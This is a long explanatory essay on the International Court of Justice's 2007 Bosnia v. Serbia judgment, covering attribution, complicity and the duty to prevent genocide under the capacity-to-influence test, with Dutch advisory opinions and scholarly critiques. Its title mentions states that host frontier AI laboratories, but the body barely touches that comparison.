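# The duty to prevent genocide in Bosnia v. Serbia, the capacity-to-influence test, and states that host or fund frontier AI laboratories

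## The Srebrenica case and the three grounds of responsibility

The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, decided *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* on 26 February 2007. The Court held that Serbia had neither committed genocide in the Bosnian war of 1992–95 nor been an accomplice to it. But it held that Serbia had broken a separate duty to try to prevent the massacre of July 1995 at Srebrenica, a town in eastern Bosnia. Article I of the 1948 Genocide Convention imposes this duty to prevent, which requires a state to act against genocide by others. How much a state must do depends heavily on its capacity to influence the people likely to commit the crime. Serbia had more influence over the Bosnian Serb army than any other state had, and in the Court's view it did nothing to use that influence.

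Many governments have leverage over people who might do great harm. Some arm a party to a war, and some host or fund the companies that develop the most capable AI models, though that comparison is far less settled. Whether the Court's 2007 reasoning applies to any of these governments depends on exactly what the Court decided and the facts before it.

### The war and the killings

Yugoslavia, a federation of six republics, began to break up in June 1991, when Slovenia and Croatia declared independence. Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 6 March 1992, after a referendum. In the census of March 1991, about 44 per cent of its population described themselves as Muslims, 31 per cent as Serbs and 17 per cent as Croats. Many Bosnian Serbs did not want to belong to the new state. Their members of parliament had already set up their own assembly, and in January 1992 they proclaimed a republic, later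 renamed Republika Srpska. It never gained recognition as a state, but it controlled much territory.

Serbia and Montenegro stayed together as the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, which later changed its name. Montenegro left in June 2006, so Serbia was the only respondent when the Court ruled. "Serbia" is the simplest name for the state at every stage.

In May 1992 the old federal army formally withdrew from Bosnia. Its Bosnian Serb soldiers stayed behind with their equipment and joined the new army of Republika Srpska (the VRS), commanded by General Ratko Mladić. Belgrade kept supplying the VRS. Richard Dannatt, a British general who testified for Bosnia, cited figures that Mladić had given the Bosnian Serb assembly in April 1995. According to those figures, the VRS had inherited 42.2 per cent of its infantry ammunition from the old federal army, and the new Yugoslav army met 47 per cent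 of the VRS's requirements. A personnel office in Belgrade handled pay, promotions and pensions for some VRS officers. Bosnia counted around 1,800 of these, while Serbia put the total number of VRS officers at roughly 14,000. Bosnia also argued that the national bank in Belgrade created the credit that funded Republika Srpska's budget.

Serbia disputed much of this and described any financing as ordinary loans, but it offered no evidence of how else the Bosnian Serbs had covered their deficit. The Court found that Serbia was providing "considerable military and financial support", and that withdrawing it would have left the Bosnian Serb leaders with far fewer options.

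Srebrenica was a mainly Muslim enclave inside territory that the Bosnian Serbs wanted. The UN Security Council had declared it a "safe area" in April 1993, and by January 1995 about 600 Dutch peacekeepers were there. The VRS then refused to let Dutch soldiers back in from leave, which cut the force by at least 150, and restricted the convoys that brought food. It attacked on 6 July with orders only to shrink the enclave to the town itself, but its troops met so little resistance that the leadership decided to take the town too. The town fell on 11 July.

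Between 20,000 and 30,000 people fled to the UN base at nearby Potočari. From 12 July, Bosnian Serb soldiers and police separated out the men and the boys over about sixteen, and bused about 25,000 women, children and elderly people to territory held by the Bosnian government. The Bosnian Serb forces then killed more than 7,000 of the men, including many they had caught fleeing through the woods. Most of the killing took place over four days, from 13 to 16 July, and this speed later became very important in law.

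### A court with power over genocide and nothing else

Bosnia had filed its case well before these events, on 20 March 1993. *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention* (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007) describes it as the first in which one country sued another for breaches of the Convention. Within three weeks the Court issued provisional measures, which are binding interim orders, telling Serbia to take all measures within its power to prevent genocide. In particular, Serbia had to ensure that armed units it supported, and anyone subject to its "control, direction or influence", did not commit genocide. The Court repeated the order in September 1993. By the time Srebrenica fell, the order, which explicitly covered people under Serbia's influence, had been in force for more than two years.

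The case took fourteen years to reach a final judgment. Serbia objected to the Court's jurisdiction and lost in 1996. It then filed counter-claims accusing Bosnia of genocide against Serbs. According to the International Court of Justice's overview of the case, *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide*, Belgrade withdrew them in 2001. In 1999 the Serb member of Bosnia's three-person presidency tried to drop the suit, but his colleagues said the presidency had made no such decision. After a change of government in Belgrade, Serbia raised a new objection. It argued that it had joined the United Nations only in 2000 and so could not have been a proper party before the Court in 1993. The Court answered that its 1996 ruling had settled jurisdiction for good, though five of the fifteen judges disagreed.

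In Article I of the Genocide Convention, the parties confirm that genocide is a crime under international law and "undertake to prevent and to punish" it. Article II lists five acts, including killing members of a group and causing them serious bodily or mental harm, that amount to genocide if the perpetrators intend to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, as such. This intent, which lawyers call specific intent, separates genocide from other mass killing. Article III adds related offences, including complicity. Under Article IX, any party to a dispute about the Convention's interpretation, application or fulfilment may bring the dispute to the International Court of Justice.

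Article IX was the only basis for the Court's jurisdiction, so the judges could not rule on war crimes, crimes against humanity or human rights breaches in the war, however well Bosnia proved them. The Court added that such obligations bind states even where no court has jurisdiction over them. The judges accepted that massive killings had taken place across Bosnia and that camp guards had beaten, raped and tortured Muslim prisoners. But after fourteen years of litigation about the whole war, they found conclusive proof of specific intent only for the Srebrenica massacre. To show intent elsewhere, Bosnia pointed to the Bosnian Serb leaders' declared war aims of 1992 and to the pattern of atrocities over many towns and several years. The Court replied that an enlarged Serb state required the removal of the Muslims but not necessarily their destruction, and that a pattern of conduct proves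 genocidal intent only if it could point to nothing else.

There was proof of genocidal intent at Srebrenica. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which the Security Council set up in 1993 to try individuals, had already convicted a VRS general, Radislav Krstić, for his part in the killings. The trial judges convicted him of genocide, and the appeal judges reduced this to aiding and abetting genocide. The tribunal found that some members of the VRS Main Staff intended to destroy the Muslim community of Srebrenica, about 40,000 people, as a substantial part of the Muslims of Bosnia. The International Court of Justice agreed, and also agreed that the intent formed only on about 12 or 13 July, after the town had fallen.

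Serbia also argued that the Convention obliges states to prevent and punish the crimes of individuals, but does not prohibit states from committing genocide themselves. The Convention has no express prohibition, but the Court found an implied one, since it would be paradoxical for states to have a duty to stop genocide by others while remaining free to commit it through their own organs. Judges Shi, Koroma and Owada did not accept this reading. Under it, Serbia could be responsible on any of three grounds: the killings counted as its own acts, it had been complicit in them, or it had failed to prevent them. The Court considered the grounds in that order because, if Serbia had committed the genocide, there would be no need to ask whether it had tried to prevent it.

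### Attribution

Attribution means treating the acts of a person or group as acts of the state. Its rules are part of customary international law, and the International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists, has written them down in its Articles on State Responsibility. The Court required "fully conclusive" evidence, the standard it applies to exceptionally grave charges.

A state is always responsible for the acts of its own organs, such as its ministries, army and police. Bosnia argued that VRS officers had remained Serbian officers, saying that Belgrade paid their salaries until 2002 and had processed Mladić's promotion to colonel general in June 1994. The Court was not persuaded that being paid by Serbia made the officers Serbian organs. The president of Republika Srpska had appointed them to their commands, and they acted on its behalf. Serbia's army had taken part in earlier operations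 in Bosnia, as the Security Council had repeatedly complained, but Bosnia had not shown that the army took part in the massacre.

A group outside the state's formal structure can still count as one of its organs if it acts in "complete dependence" on the state. This test comes from *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), in which Nicaragua sought to hold the United States responsible for the conduct of the contras, rebels who had American backing. The Court reasoned that a state should not escape responsibility by acting through a body whose independence is a fiction. If the dependence is complete, everything the group does in that role is attributed to the state. The threshold is therefore high, and the group must be merely the state's instrument, with no real autonomy. Neither the contras nor the VRS met it. By July 1995 Belgrade and the Bosnian Serb leaders disagreed over strategy, which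 the Court took as a sign that the Bosnian Serb leaders had a "qualified, but real, margin of independence". It reached this conclusion even though it accepted that Republika Srpska could not have carried out its most important military operations without Serbian support.

Effective control, the other test from 1986, concerns a state's control over a particular operation rather than its overall relationship with the group. If a generally independent group carries out a raid on a state's orders, that raid is attributable to the state. Under this test, Bosnia had to show that Serbian organs instructed, directed or effectively controlled the operation in which the killings took place. General support for the VRS was not enough. Bosnia objected that genocide is an unusual crime, made up of many acts spread over time and place, so the Court should ask who controlled the campaign as a whole. The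 Court rejected this argument, holding that the rules of attribution are the same for every wrongful act unless states have clearly agreed on a special rule.

Two long studies that Serbia put forward, both published in 2002, show how demanding the effective control test is. The study by the Netherlands Institute for War Documentation concluded that Belgrade had known of the planned attack on the enclave, and the one by the US Central Intelligence Agency reported indications that Serbian units might have contributed to the battle. But neither found evidence that Serbian forces or officials were involved in the executions, which constituted the genocide. Knowing of the assault, and perhaps even contributing troops to it, did not give Serbia effective control over what the VRS did with its prisoners afterwards. The Court wrote that all the indications were that members of the VRS Main Staff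 had made the decision to kill the men, without instructions from Belgrade.

In 1999 the appeal judges of the Yugoslav tribunal had applied a looser test, "overall control", in the case of a Bosnian Serb named Duško Tadić. Under this test, a state is responsible for the acts of an organised armed force over which it has general control, even without proof that it directed each operation. The judges had found that Serbia had such control over the Bosnian Serb forces. If the International Court of Justice had followed them, Bosnia's case would have been much easier to prove, though success was perhaps not certain, since the links had weakened by 1995 and the Court never applied the looser test to the events of that July.

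The Court gave three reasons for declining to adopt the tribunal's overall control test. First, the tribunal tries individuals and did not need to rule on state responsibility. Second, the tribunal had needed to decide only whether the war in Bosnia was international, and the degree of involvement that makes a war international may differ from the degree that makes a state responsible for a particular crime in it. Third, a state is responsible only for its own conduct, a principle that the overall control test "stretches too far, almost to breaking point". The third reason is the strongest. The first concerns who should decide the question and has little bearing on which answer is right.

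The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007) sets out the dissent of the Court's Vice-President, Awn Al-Khasawneh. He argued that the effective control test suited the facts of Nicaragua but not those of this case, because Serbia and the Bosnian Serbs shared an ethnicity and a purpose that included ethnic cleansing. His argument has force, since a state has little need to issue orders to people who already want what it wants. Still, sharing an aim with a group is different from controlling it. The shared purpose he named was also the expulsion of Muslims, and the majority found no proof that Belgrade knew of the later decision to kill the men of Srebrenica.

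Al-Khasawneh's complaint about the evidence is harder to answer. Serbia had produced records of its Supreme Defence Council with passages blacked out, citing military secrecy and national security. Bosnia asked the Court to demand the full texts, but the Court declined, observing that Bosnia already had extensive material, above all from the tribunal. Al-Khasawneh thought the judges should have sought the full records, and that Serbia's refusal to release them should at least have led the Court to accept inferences more freely. The missing passages could still have been important despite Bosnia's other documents, since they came from the body whose papers were most likely to settle how much Belgrade directed.

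Al-Khasawneh also gave weight to a statement by Serbia's Council of Ministers in June 2005, after a Belgrade television channel had shown film of a paramilitary unit, the Scorpions, murdering six Muslim prisoners. The ministers condemned the killings and blamed an undemocratic regime of terror. He read this as an admission of responsibility, but the majority considered the statement political, noting that Serbia's lawyers were denying responsibility in court at the time and continued to do so. Only Judge ad hoc Ahmed Mahiou, whom Bosnia had appointed, joined him in voting that Serbia had committed genocide.

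### Complicity

A state that did not commit genocide may still be complicit in it, which under the Convention means knowingly giving aid or assistance to those who commit it. The Court saw no substantive difference between this and the general rule that a state is responsible if it knowingly helps another state commit a wrong.

Serbia's political, military and financial help had begun long before July 1995 and continued during the massacre, and the Court thought there was "little doubt" that the killers had used resources they owed, at least in part, to Serbian policy. The complicity claim failed because Bosnia did not prove that Belgrade had the required knowledge. An accomplice must at least be aware of the perpetrators' specific intent, and the Court left open whether it must also share that intent. Bosnia therefore had to prove that Belgrade was supplying the VRS when it clearly knew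 that genocide was imminent or in progress. Knowledge that a massacre was coming would not have been enough unless Belgrade also knew that the killers meant to destroy the group.

The speed of the killing helped Serbia on complicity. The VRS leaders decided on it only shortly before they carried it out, and nobody proved conclusively that they told Belgrade. Aid counts towards complicity only from the moment the giver has the necessary awareness, so the ammunition, salaries and credit Serbia had supplied in the three years before mid-July 1995 could not replace proof of what Belgrade knew in those few days. The Court found Serbia not complicit by eleven votes to four. Judges Keith and Bennouna, who had agreed with the majority on attribution, dissented on this point with Al-Khasawneh and Mahiou. The strict standard of proof probably mattered, since the Court spoke of facts not established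 "beyond any doubt", and few internal deliberations of a wartime government could be proved to that standard.

### Failure to prevent

The remaining ground was the duty to prevent genocide under Article I. The Court held that this duty stands on its own, rejecting Serbia's suggestion that it amounted to little more than a duty to legislate against genocide and prosecute offenders, measures that also deter it. Nor does the duty end when a state refers the matter to the United Nations. It is an obligation of conduct, so a state must use the means reasonably available to it to try to prevent genocide, but need not succeed. The Court assesses that effort by a standard of due diligence, in which the leading consideration is the state's capacity to influence the perpetrators. The state must act once it knows, or should know, of a serious risk of genocide.

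Bosnia therefore no longer had to find an order from Belgrade, or a message telling Belgrade what the VRS had decided. The standard of proof also changed slightly, from fully conclusive evidence to "a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation", but this probably helped Bosnia less than the change in what it had to prove.

The Court found that Serbia's political, military and financial links with the Bosnian Serbs gave it a position of influence over them unlike that of any other party to the Convention. It also found that Belgrade could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk of genocide once the VRS had decided to occupy the enclave. President Slobodan Milošević knew of the hatred between the two communities around Srebrenica, and foreign officials were telling him of their alarm while the killing went on. On 14 July Carl Bildt, the European Union's negotiator,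 met him outside Belgrade and pressed him to get the Red Cross access to the prisoners. Milošević said he had no control over the matter. Mladić arrived a few hours into the meeting, and with Milošević's intervention the parties seemed to reach an agreement in principle.

On 10 July, Milošević told a UN representative to expect little of him because the Bosnian Serbs did not listen to him. The Court rejected the claim that Serbia's leaders were powerless, writing that it "hardly tallies with their known influence over the VRS". Serbia had not shown that it took any step to avert the killings, which was enough for the Court to find a breach.

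The Court did not reconcile its conclusion that Serbia's organs "did nothing" with its use of evidence that Milošević had warned Mladić. Wesley Clark, an American general, had testified before the Yugoslav tribunal that Milošević once told him he had warned Mladić "not to do this" and that Mladić had not listened. Milošević denied having said so. The Court cited his remarks to Mladić as a sign that Belgrade understood the danger, but such a warning would also have been an action, however feeble. The finding of breach would stand either way, because one warning falls well below the best efforts of a government that was helping to supply and pay Mladić's army.

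Twelve judges supported the finding that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide. Tomka, Skotnikov and Milenko Kreća, the judge Serbia had chosen for the case, opposed it. Shi and Koroma joined the majority even though they had voted that the Court lacked jurisdiction and denied that a state can commit genocide under the Convention. They would have preferred to base the finding on Security Council resolutions, which in their view identified several moments when Belgrade could have acted but did not. Al-Khasawneh also joined the majority, though he considered Serbia's part in the massacre more active than a failure to prevent it.

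The Court thought it especially important to keep failure to prevent apart from complicity, and it named two differences. Complicity requires a positive act, while a state can breach the duty to prevent by doing nothing. An accomplice must know that genocide is imminent or under way, while for the duty to prevent it is enough that the state knew, or should have known, of a serious danger. Attribution completes the comparison:

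| Ground | Conduct required | Link to the perpetrators | Knowledge or intent required | Finding on Serbia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | An act: the genocide itself, as the state's own conduct | They are organs of the state, depend on it completely, or act on its instructions or under its effective control | Specific intent to destroy the group | Not responsible, 13–2 |
| Complicity | An act: aid or assistance that enables or facilitates the genocide | Support for them; no control needed | Full awareness of the genocide, including the perpetrators' specific intent | Not responsible, 11–4 |
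| Failure to prevent | An omission: not using the means available | Capacity to influence them; neither control nor aid needed | The state knew, or should have known, of a serious risk | Responsible, 12–3 |

Most of the remaining votes, which the Court's summary lists judge by judge, were lopsided. The Court found, each by thirteen to two, that Serbia had neither conspired to commit genocide nor incited it, that Serbia had disobeyed the interim orders of 1993, and that a declaration was sufficient redress, without compensation. It found by fourteen to one that Serbia had failed to hand Mladić over to the Yugoslav tribunal, and by the same margin it ordered Serbia to take immediate steps to comply with its duty to punish. The closest vote was on jurisdiction, at ten to five.

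### The same support, judged twice

Serbia's political, military and financial support for the Bosnian Serbs came up under all three grounds, and the evidence for it hardly changed from one to the next. For attribution, the Court asked whether the arms, money and salaries left the VRS any independence. They did, so the VRS's decisions were not attributable to Serbia. For failure to prevent, the Court asked whether the same support put Serbia in a position to influence those decisions. It plainly did, because an army that makes its own decisions may still have to listen to the government that supplies almost half of what it needs.

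## What capacity to influence means

The Genocide Convention does not mention influence, and beyond the undertaking in Article I it gives little guidance on how states should prevent genocide. Article V requires them to pass criminal laws, and Article VIII lets them call on the United Nations to act. Gattini (2007) points out in *Breach of the Obligation to Prevent and Reparation Thereof* that the treaty gives no indication of what "prevention" means.

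The 1948 draft of the Genocide Convention put the undertaking to prevent genocide in the preamble, where it might have carried less weight. Belgium wanted it in the operative text, and the Netherlands proposed a version in which states would prevent and punish genocide "in accordance with the following articles". Denmark objected to that phrase, and the drafters moved the undertaking to Article I without it. In 2007 the International Court of Justice relied on both changes to confirm that Article I imposes a duty of its own, beyond those in the later articles. Because Article I doesn't list the measures a state must take, the judges had to work out how to tell whether a state had done enough, which they did mainly in paragraph 430 of the judgment.

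### How hard a state must try

As an obligation of conduct, the duty requires a state to use "all means reasonably available" to prevent genocide so far as possible. Token efforts are therefore not enough. A government that could both complain to the likely killers and cut off their fuel does not meet the standard by only complaining.

"Reasonably" softens the demand, but the Court did not explain what makes a measure unreasonable. The Dutch government's *Kabinetsreactie op het advies van de Commissie van Advies inzake Volkenrechtelijke Vraagstukken* (2025), a reply to its advisers on international law, states that a measure does not count as reasonably available if the government expects it to endanger national security. Some such limit is sensible, since nobody expects a state to invite an attack on itself. But governments that arm an ally usually believe that doing so serves their own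 security. If that belief were enough to excuse them, the duty would often require the least of the states with the most influence.

The Court added that a state becomes responsible if it "manifestly failed" to take measures that were within its power and might have contributed to preventing the genocide. A measure might have contributed even if it was unlikely to work, so that condition is easy to meet, but a manifest failure is harder to show. A government that takes three of the four steps open to it has not used all reasonable means, yet its failure may not be manifest. In the Court's view, Serbia had done nothing, so the judges did not need to decide how much would have been enough.

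Forlati (2011), in *The Legal Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, questions why only manifest failures should count. In 2005 the same Court held Uganda responsible for failing to protect people in Congolese territory it occupied, without asking whether the failure was manifest. The European Court of Human Rights expressly rejected a similar threshold in *Osman v. United Kingdom*, a case about the duty of the police to protect life. Forlati suggests that the Court required a manifest failure for genocide because the duty to prevent it reaches much further. Human rights duties mostly concern places and people under a state's own jurisdiction, while the duty to prevent genocide also covers events abroad. Governments need more discretion there, and a finding against one of them could easily look political. The Court gave no reason for the threshold, so this is Forlati's reconstruction, but it fits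 the rest of the Court's paragraph well.

The judges added that due diligence requires an assessment of the concrete facts, so the same conduct may be enough from one state and too little from another. They said that "various parameters" matter but named only one, the state's capacity to "influence effectively" the action of people likely to commit genocide or already committing it.

Influence is much weaker than the effective control that would make the killings the state's own acts. Elsewhere in the judgment, the Court contrasted people over whom a state has "a certain influence" with people it controls so firmly that their conduct counts as its own. A state has influence if it can give the perpetrators a reason to act differently, even if they can ignore that reason.

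### Distance, links and legal limits

According to the Court, a state's capacity to influence depends "among other things" on its distance from the events and the strength of its links with the main actors. This capacity must also be judged by legal criteria.

Geographical distance is the least reliable of these guides. Neighbouring states tend to have influence because they can often close a border, watch troop movements or stop a convoy. But a nearby state may have no influence while a distant one has a good deal, as the CAVV, the Netherlands' independent advisory committee on international law, notes in its opinion on the duty, *De verplichting van derde staten om genocide te voorkomen* (August 2025). The committee refers to a study of France's opportunity to prevent the 1994 genocide in Rwanda.

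The second factor is how closely the state's authorities are tied to the main actors, whether politically or through "links of all other kinds". Arms, money, trade, training and personal ties between leaders could all qualify. The CAVV adds that the quality of the relationship matters, because a warning from a friendly state carries more weight than one from a hostile state. The Court was concerned with links to the people who might commit the crime, who are not always the government of the country where it happens. A state may have excellent relations with a government but no contact with the militia that threatens a minority there.

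The legal criteria are harder to interpret. The Court said that every state may act only within the limits of international law, so its capacity may vary with its "particular legal position" towards the situation and the people involved. Gattini calls this "rather obscure". He argues that if the Court meant that a state has a greater duty over its own territory and the people it controls, the sentence was superfluous, because distance and links already cover that. He thinks the judges were more concerned with limits, above all the ban on using force without UN authority.

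The sentence can reasonably be read as both limiting a state's capacity and adding to it. It certainly restricts strong states. A country whose air force could destroy a militia's bases has no lawful capacity to do so without the territorial state's consent, Security Council authority or a valid claim of self-defence. But a government also has legal powers on its own territory, where it can arrest people, search their premises and freeze their bank accounts, and no other government can lawfully send its police to do this. These powers differ from physical closeness and political friendship, so the reading that Gattini considers superfluous may add something. The CAVV goes further and holds that a colonial past, or another relationship that brings special responsibility for a state or group, also counts.

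The legal limits are tightest before any killing starts. States often respond to violations with countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts, such as suspending a treaty obligation, that become lawful as a response to another state's wrong. The Dutch government maintains that a mere risk of genocide cannot justify countermeasures, since no wrong has yet occurred, but adds that war crimes or other violations will usually have taken place by then and may justify them. A state needs no such justification for retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful steps such as refusing weapons, denying visas, withdrawing overflight rights or ending voluntary aid. The more a state's influence depends on help it was never obliged to give, the less international law restricts the use of that influence.

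The only legal limit the Court named is international law. A government therefore cannot simply answer that its own statutes gave it no power to stop a payment or a shipment. Both the law of treaties and the law of state responsibility bar a state from relying on its internal law to excuse a breach of an international obligation. A government that lacks a power it needs should normally ask its legislature for it.

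Domestic law can still matter indirectly. A parliament may be unable to pass a statute in the days before a massacre, which affects what measures were reasonably available to the state, though this would hardly help a government that had known of the danger for a year. Some domestic guarantees, such as the right to a fair trial, also appear in human rights treaties, so a state that respects them is observing a limit set by international law.

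### Why futility and territory are no defence

The Court held that it is irrelevant whether a state claims "or even proves" that its best efforts would have failed to stop the killing. The duty to prevent genocide is an obligation of conduct, so a state breaches it by not trying. Such a claim is also generally difficult to prove.

The Court's third reason is that several states, each doing its part, might together prevent a genocide that none of them could prevent alone. Suppose five countries each supply a fifth of an army's fuel. Each can truthfully say that the army would keep moving without its share. If that were a defence, all five could go on selling, although together they could stop the army.

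However, the Court did not oblige states to take measures that could have no effect even in combination with what others do. A state with no useful means is therefore in a different position from one whose means were probably too weak to prevent genocide on their own.

In paragraph 183 the Court also observed that the obligations in Article I, including the duty to prevent, are not "on their face limited by territory" and apply wherever a state may be able to act in ways that meet them. It contrasted them with Article VI, which requires trials in the state where the genocide took place or before an international tribunal. The Court could therefore fault Serbia for failing to prevent the Srebrenica massacre, but not for failing to try the killers in its own courts, because the massacre happened in Bosnia.

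This went beyond what either side had argued. According to Gattini, Bosnia and Serbia had both assumed that the duty applied abroad only where a state controlled territory. Serbia's counsel Ian Brownlie warned that applying the Convention abroad without limit would be "chaotic and extra-legal". The Court replaced the territorial limit with capacity to influence. Two lawyers at Leiden, van den Herik and Irving, likewise describe the extraterritorial duty as resting on this capacity.

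### The test applied to Belgrade

The Court applied the test to Serbia quite briefly, in paragraphs 434 to 438. It began with Serbia's unmatched influence over the Bosnian Serbs, which rested on links that had weakened somewhat by July 1995 but "remained very close". The judges did not mention distance, although Serbia borders eastern Bosnia. They also did not discuss legal limits, perhaps because nothing in international law prevented Serbia from warning, pressing or ceasing to pay an army it had chosen to support.

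The Court next considered its interim orders of 1993, which referred to Serbia's "control, direction or influence". It called "influence" particularly revealing, because the word meant that the orders covered not only the people whose acts would count as Serbia's own, but also everyone with whom Serbia had close links and on whom it could exert some influence. Later in the judgment, the Court found that Serbia had broken the orders on this point, as well as the general instruction to do everything in its power to prevent genocide.

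It is uncertain how much the orders contributed to the finding under Article I. The judges said the two obligations were separate in principle, but they could not ignore the orders when assessing Serbia's conduct. Gattini concludes that Serbia was under a stricter duty than other states. However, the Court based its conclusion in paragraph 438 on Serbia's "undeniable influence" and the warnings it had received, which suggests that Serbia would have lost even without the orders. The orders are still a reason to be cautious when comparing Serbia with a state that no court has warned.

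After finding that Belgrade must have known of the serious risk, the Court held that Serbia had the means to try to prevent the massacre and had manifestly refrained from using them. But the Court never identified those means, which Gattini considers a serious weakness. He thinks cutting financial ties or imposing sanctions would have been sensible, but doubts that either could have worked quickly enough, given the speed of the killing.

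Gattini's doubt applies mainly to economic pressure, which works slowly. A direct demand from Milošević to Mladić would have taken minutes, and it had a precedent. Gattini himself recounts the British mediator David Owen's testimony that Milošević had helped to dissuade Mladić from taking Srebrenica in 1993 because he feared a bloodbath. Gattini wonders why Milošević did not apply the same pressure two years later. The 1993 episode is good evidence that Belgrade had a way to try to influence Mladić, though it does not prove that he would have listened again.

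Serbia had at least one obvious opportunity to use its influence. On 12 July 1995 the Security Council demanded that the Bosnian Serb forces withdraw from Srebrenica and let in humanitarian agencies. Judges Shi and Koroma thought this resolution marked a "moment of opportunity" that Serbia missed. If the majority had built on their view, the judgment would have given other governments a clearer idea of what the duty involves.

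### Three states facing the same risk

Suppose an armed group controls part of a country, and there is a serious risk that it will destroy a religious minority there. Three other governments, all parties to the Convention, know of the danger. The first is a neighbour that pays the group's fighters and lets weapons cross its border. The second is thousands of kilometres away and buys much of the gold the group exports. The third has no trade, aid or diplomatic contact with anyone involved. The Court did not work through a case like this, but its parameters and the measures the CAVV lists give a fair idea of what each government must do.

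The neighbour has to do the most. It should tell the commanders that their pay and weapons depend on leaving the minority unharmed, and demand access for the Red Cross. If they refuse or stall, it should stop the money, close the border to military supplies and report what it knows to the United Nations. The CAVV holds that a state with many means of pressure must use them and increase the pressure when milder steps fail. The neighbour may not send its army across the border without a legal basis for using force. If it keeps supplying the group once it knows that genocide is under way, it also risks becoming an accomplice.

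The gold buyer has no contacts among the group's commanders, but it has money that the group wants. It should threaten to stop buying and carry out the threat if nothing changes. It can also urge other buyers to join it and bar the group's leaders from entering its territory. It cannot excuse itself by saying that the group would sell the gold elsewhere, because that is the futility argument again. If gold is the group's main income, this distant buyer may have more influence than the neighbour, and the duty would then require more of it.

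The state without ties has nothing to withdraw, but it can still condemn the threats, raise the matter at the United Nations, and propose and vote for joint sanctions in its regional organisation. In the CAVV's view, states with little influence of their own must take the initiative to put the danger on the agenda of bodies such as the European Union, whose members together may have a lot of it. A court would probably not find a manifest failure if such a state had raised the matter and voted for sanctions. If it had done nothing, the outcome would depend on whether the duty applies to states with so little influence.

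### Does capacity create the duty or only scale it?

On one view, every party to the Convention has a duty to act when it learns of a serious risk, and its capacity to influence determines only how much it must do. On the other, a state without enough capacity has no duty to act. The neighbour in the example has to act on either view, but the gold buyer and the state without ties might have a duty only on the first.

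Forlati argues that knowledge of the risk is enough to trigger the duty. She relies on the order of April 1993, in which the Court pointed to a grave risk of genocide and concluded that both Bosnia and Yugoslavia had to do all in their power to prevent it. She therefore criticises a sentence in the 2007 judgment that requires a state to act "if" it has means likely to deter the suspected perpetrators. In her opinion, this condition has no basis in the Convention and gives states another excuse to do nothing.

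The CAVV reached a similar conclusion. In 2017 it had described the content of the duty as largely open, but it returned to the question in 2025 because of confusion in Dutch public debate. It then concluded that every party has its own duty to act, wherever in the world genocide threatens, even if it could not prevent the genocide alone. The greater a state's economic, political or military influence, the more concrete action the duty requires. A few days after the opinion appeared, members of parliament cited it frequently in a debate on Gaza, according to Leiden University's *Advice on Legal Obligation of Third States to Prevent Genocide*.

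Eleven years earlier, the Dutch foreign minister had received very different advice. In August 2014 he asked the Amsterdam law professor André Nollkaemper whether the Netherlands had to act against Islamic State, the jihadist group then attacking minorities in northern Iraq. In *Advies IS*, Nollkaemper (2014) accepted that the duty rests in principle on all parties, but concluded that a state has to act only if it has a strong tie to the group threatening genocide and can influence that group effectively. Economic or military strength alone is not enough. The Netherlands had no tie to Islamic State, so the Convention did not oblige it to act against the group. But it might have to stop its own nationals from joining if they intended to take part in genocide, because it had both a tie to them and power over them.

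Nollkaemper based this narrow reading on how states behave. He found hardly any practice suggesting that states accept a duty to act against genocide abroad, and noted that they had rarely if ever invoked such a duty over the atrocities in Darfur, Sudan. He thought the judgment was consistent with that record only if its criteria were read very restrictively.

The judgment gives more support to the broader view. In paragraph 430 the Court treated capacity as a factor in deciding whether a state has "duly discharged" its obligation, which makes sense only if the obligation already exists. In paragraph 461 it did make power a condition, but a very easy one to meet, because the duty falls on any party that can help to restrain genocide "in any degree". Almost every state can do that, if only by voting. The gold buyer can too, and the passage does not require it to have a close relationship with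 the group.

The argument from state practice is also weaker than it looks, because governments have an interest in not admitting a burdensome duty. Their silence over Darfur therefore does not show that they believed they had none. Practice has shifted a little since then. In 2025 the Dutch government agreed with the CAVV that every state has its own duty and must do more as its influence grows. One government's statement does not settle the meaning of a treaty, but it counts against a reading that rests on what governments accept.

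Ministers accepted only part of the opinion. They agreed that a state whose measures have no effect must consider going further, but insisted on their own discretion in choosing what to do. The committee wanted them to explain their efforts publicly, but they denied that the Convention requires this, because quiet diplomacy sometimes works better. They also stressed that Serbia's position had been exceptional, because it was close to the scene and had a shared history and strong financial, political and military ties with the killers.

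The ministers are probably right that the law lets them keep their efforts private, since nothing in Article I requires a public account. But doing so is risky, because the Court found against Serbia for having "not shown" that it took any initiative. A government that relies on confidential warnings would be wise to keep a record of them.

### Objections to the test

The most common complaint is that the test is too vague. Gattini writes that the Court replaced the familiar idea of jurisdiction with a new, much vaguer one, and that most of its arguments seem conveniently tailored to the case before it. A government that wants to comply cannot easily tell in advance whether it has enough influence to matter or which measures a court would expect.

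Forlati replies that no duty of due diligence specifies the required conduct in advance. In human rights law, courts and monitoring committees fill in the details case by case. She concedes that the International Court of Justice largely passed up the chance to do this, and that the Convention has no monitoring committee. She proposes guidelines on the minimum that states must do, which would let a court find a breach even where the failure was less blatant than Serbia's. More practically, D'Alessandra and Singh argue that states' existing obligations require them to examine their own capacity to prevent atrocities. A government that has listed its aid, contracts, contacts and legal powers has removed one source of uncertainty, and would find it harder to claim later that it had no influence.

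These replies reduce the vagueness but do not remove it. The test gives a clear answer for a state that arms and pays the killers and does nothing to restrain them. The answer is much less clear for the gold buyer that suspends half its purchases, and the objection still largely applies in that case.

Judge Skotnikov, who voted against the finding on prevention, doubted that the Court should have read Article I this way. By Gattini's account, he complained that the judges "came up with an initiative" that neither party had requested, to make a vague and political appeal to the nations of the world. The drafting history weakens part of his objection, since it shows that states deliberately made prevention a separate undertaking. It gives less support to the test of influence, which appears nowhere in the text. Forlati accepts that the Court may have departed from the drafters' general approach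 by extending the duty abroad, but defends the result under the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation. She argues that the Convention would otherwise have had a significant gap.

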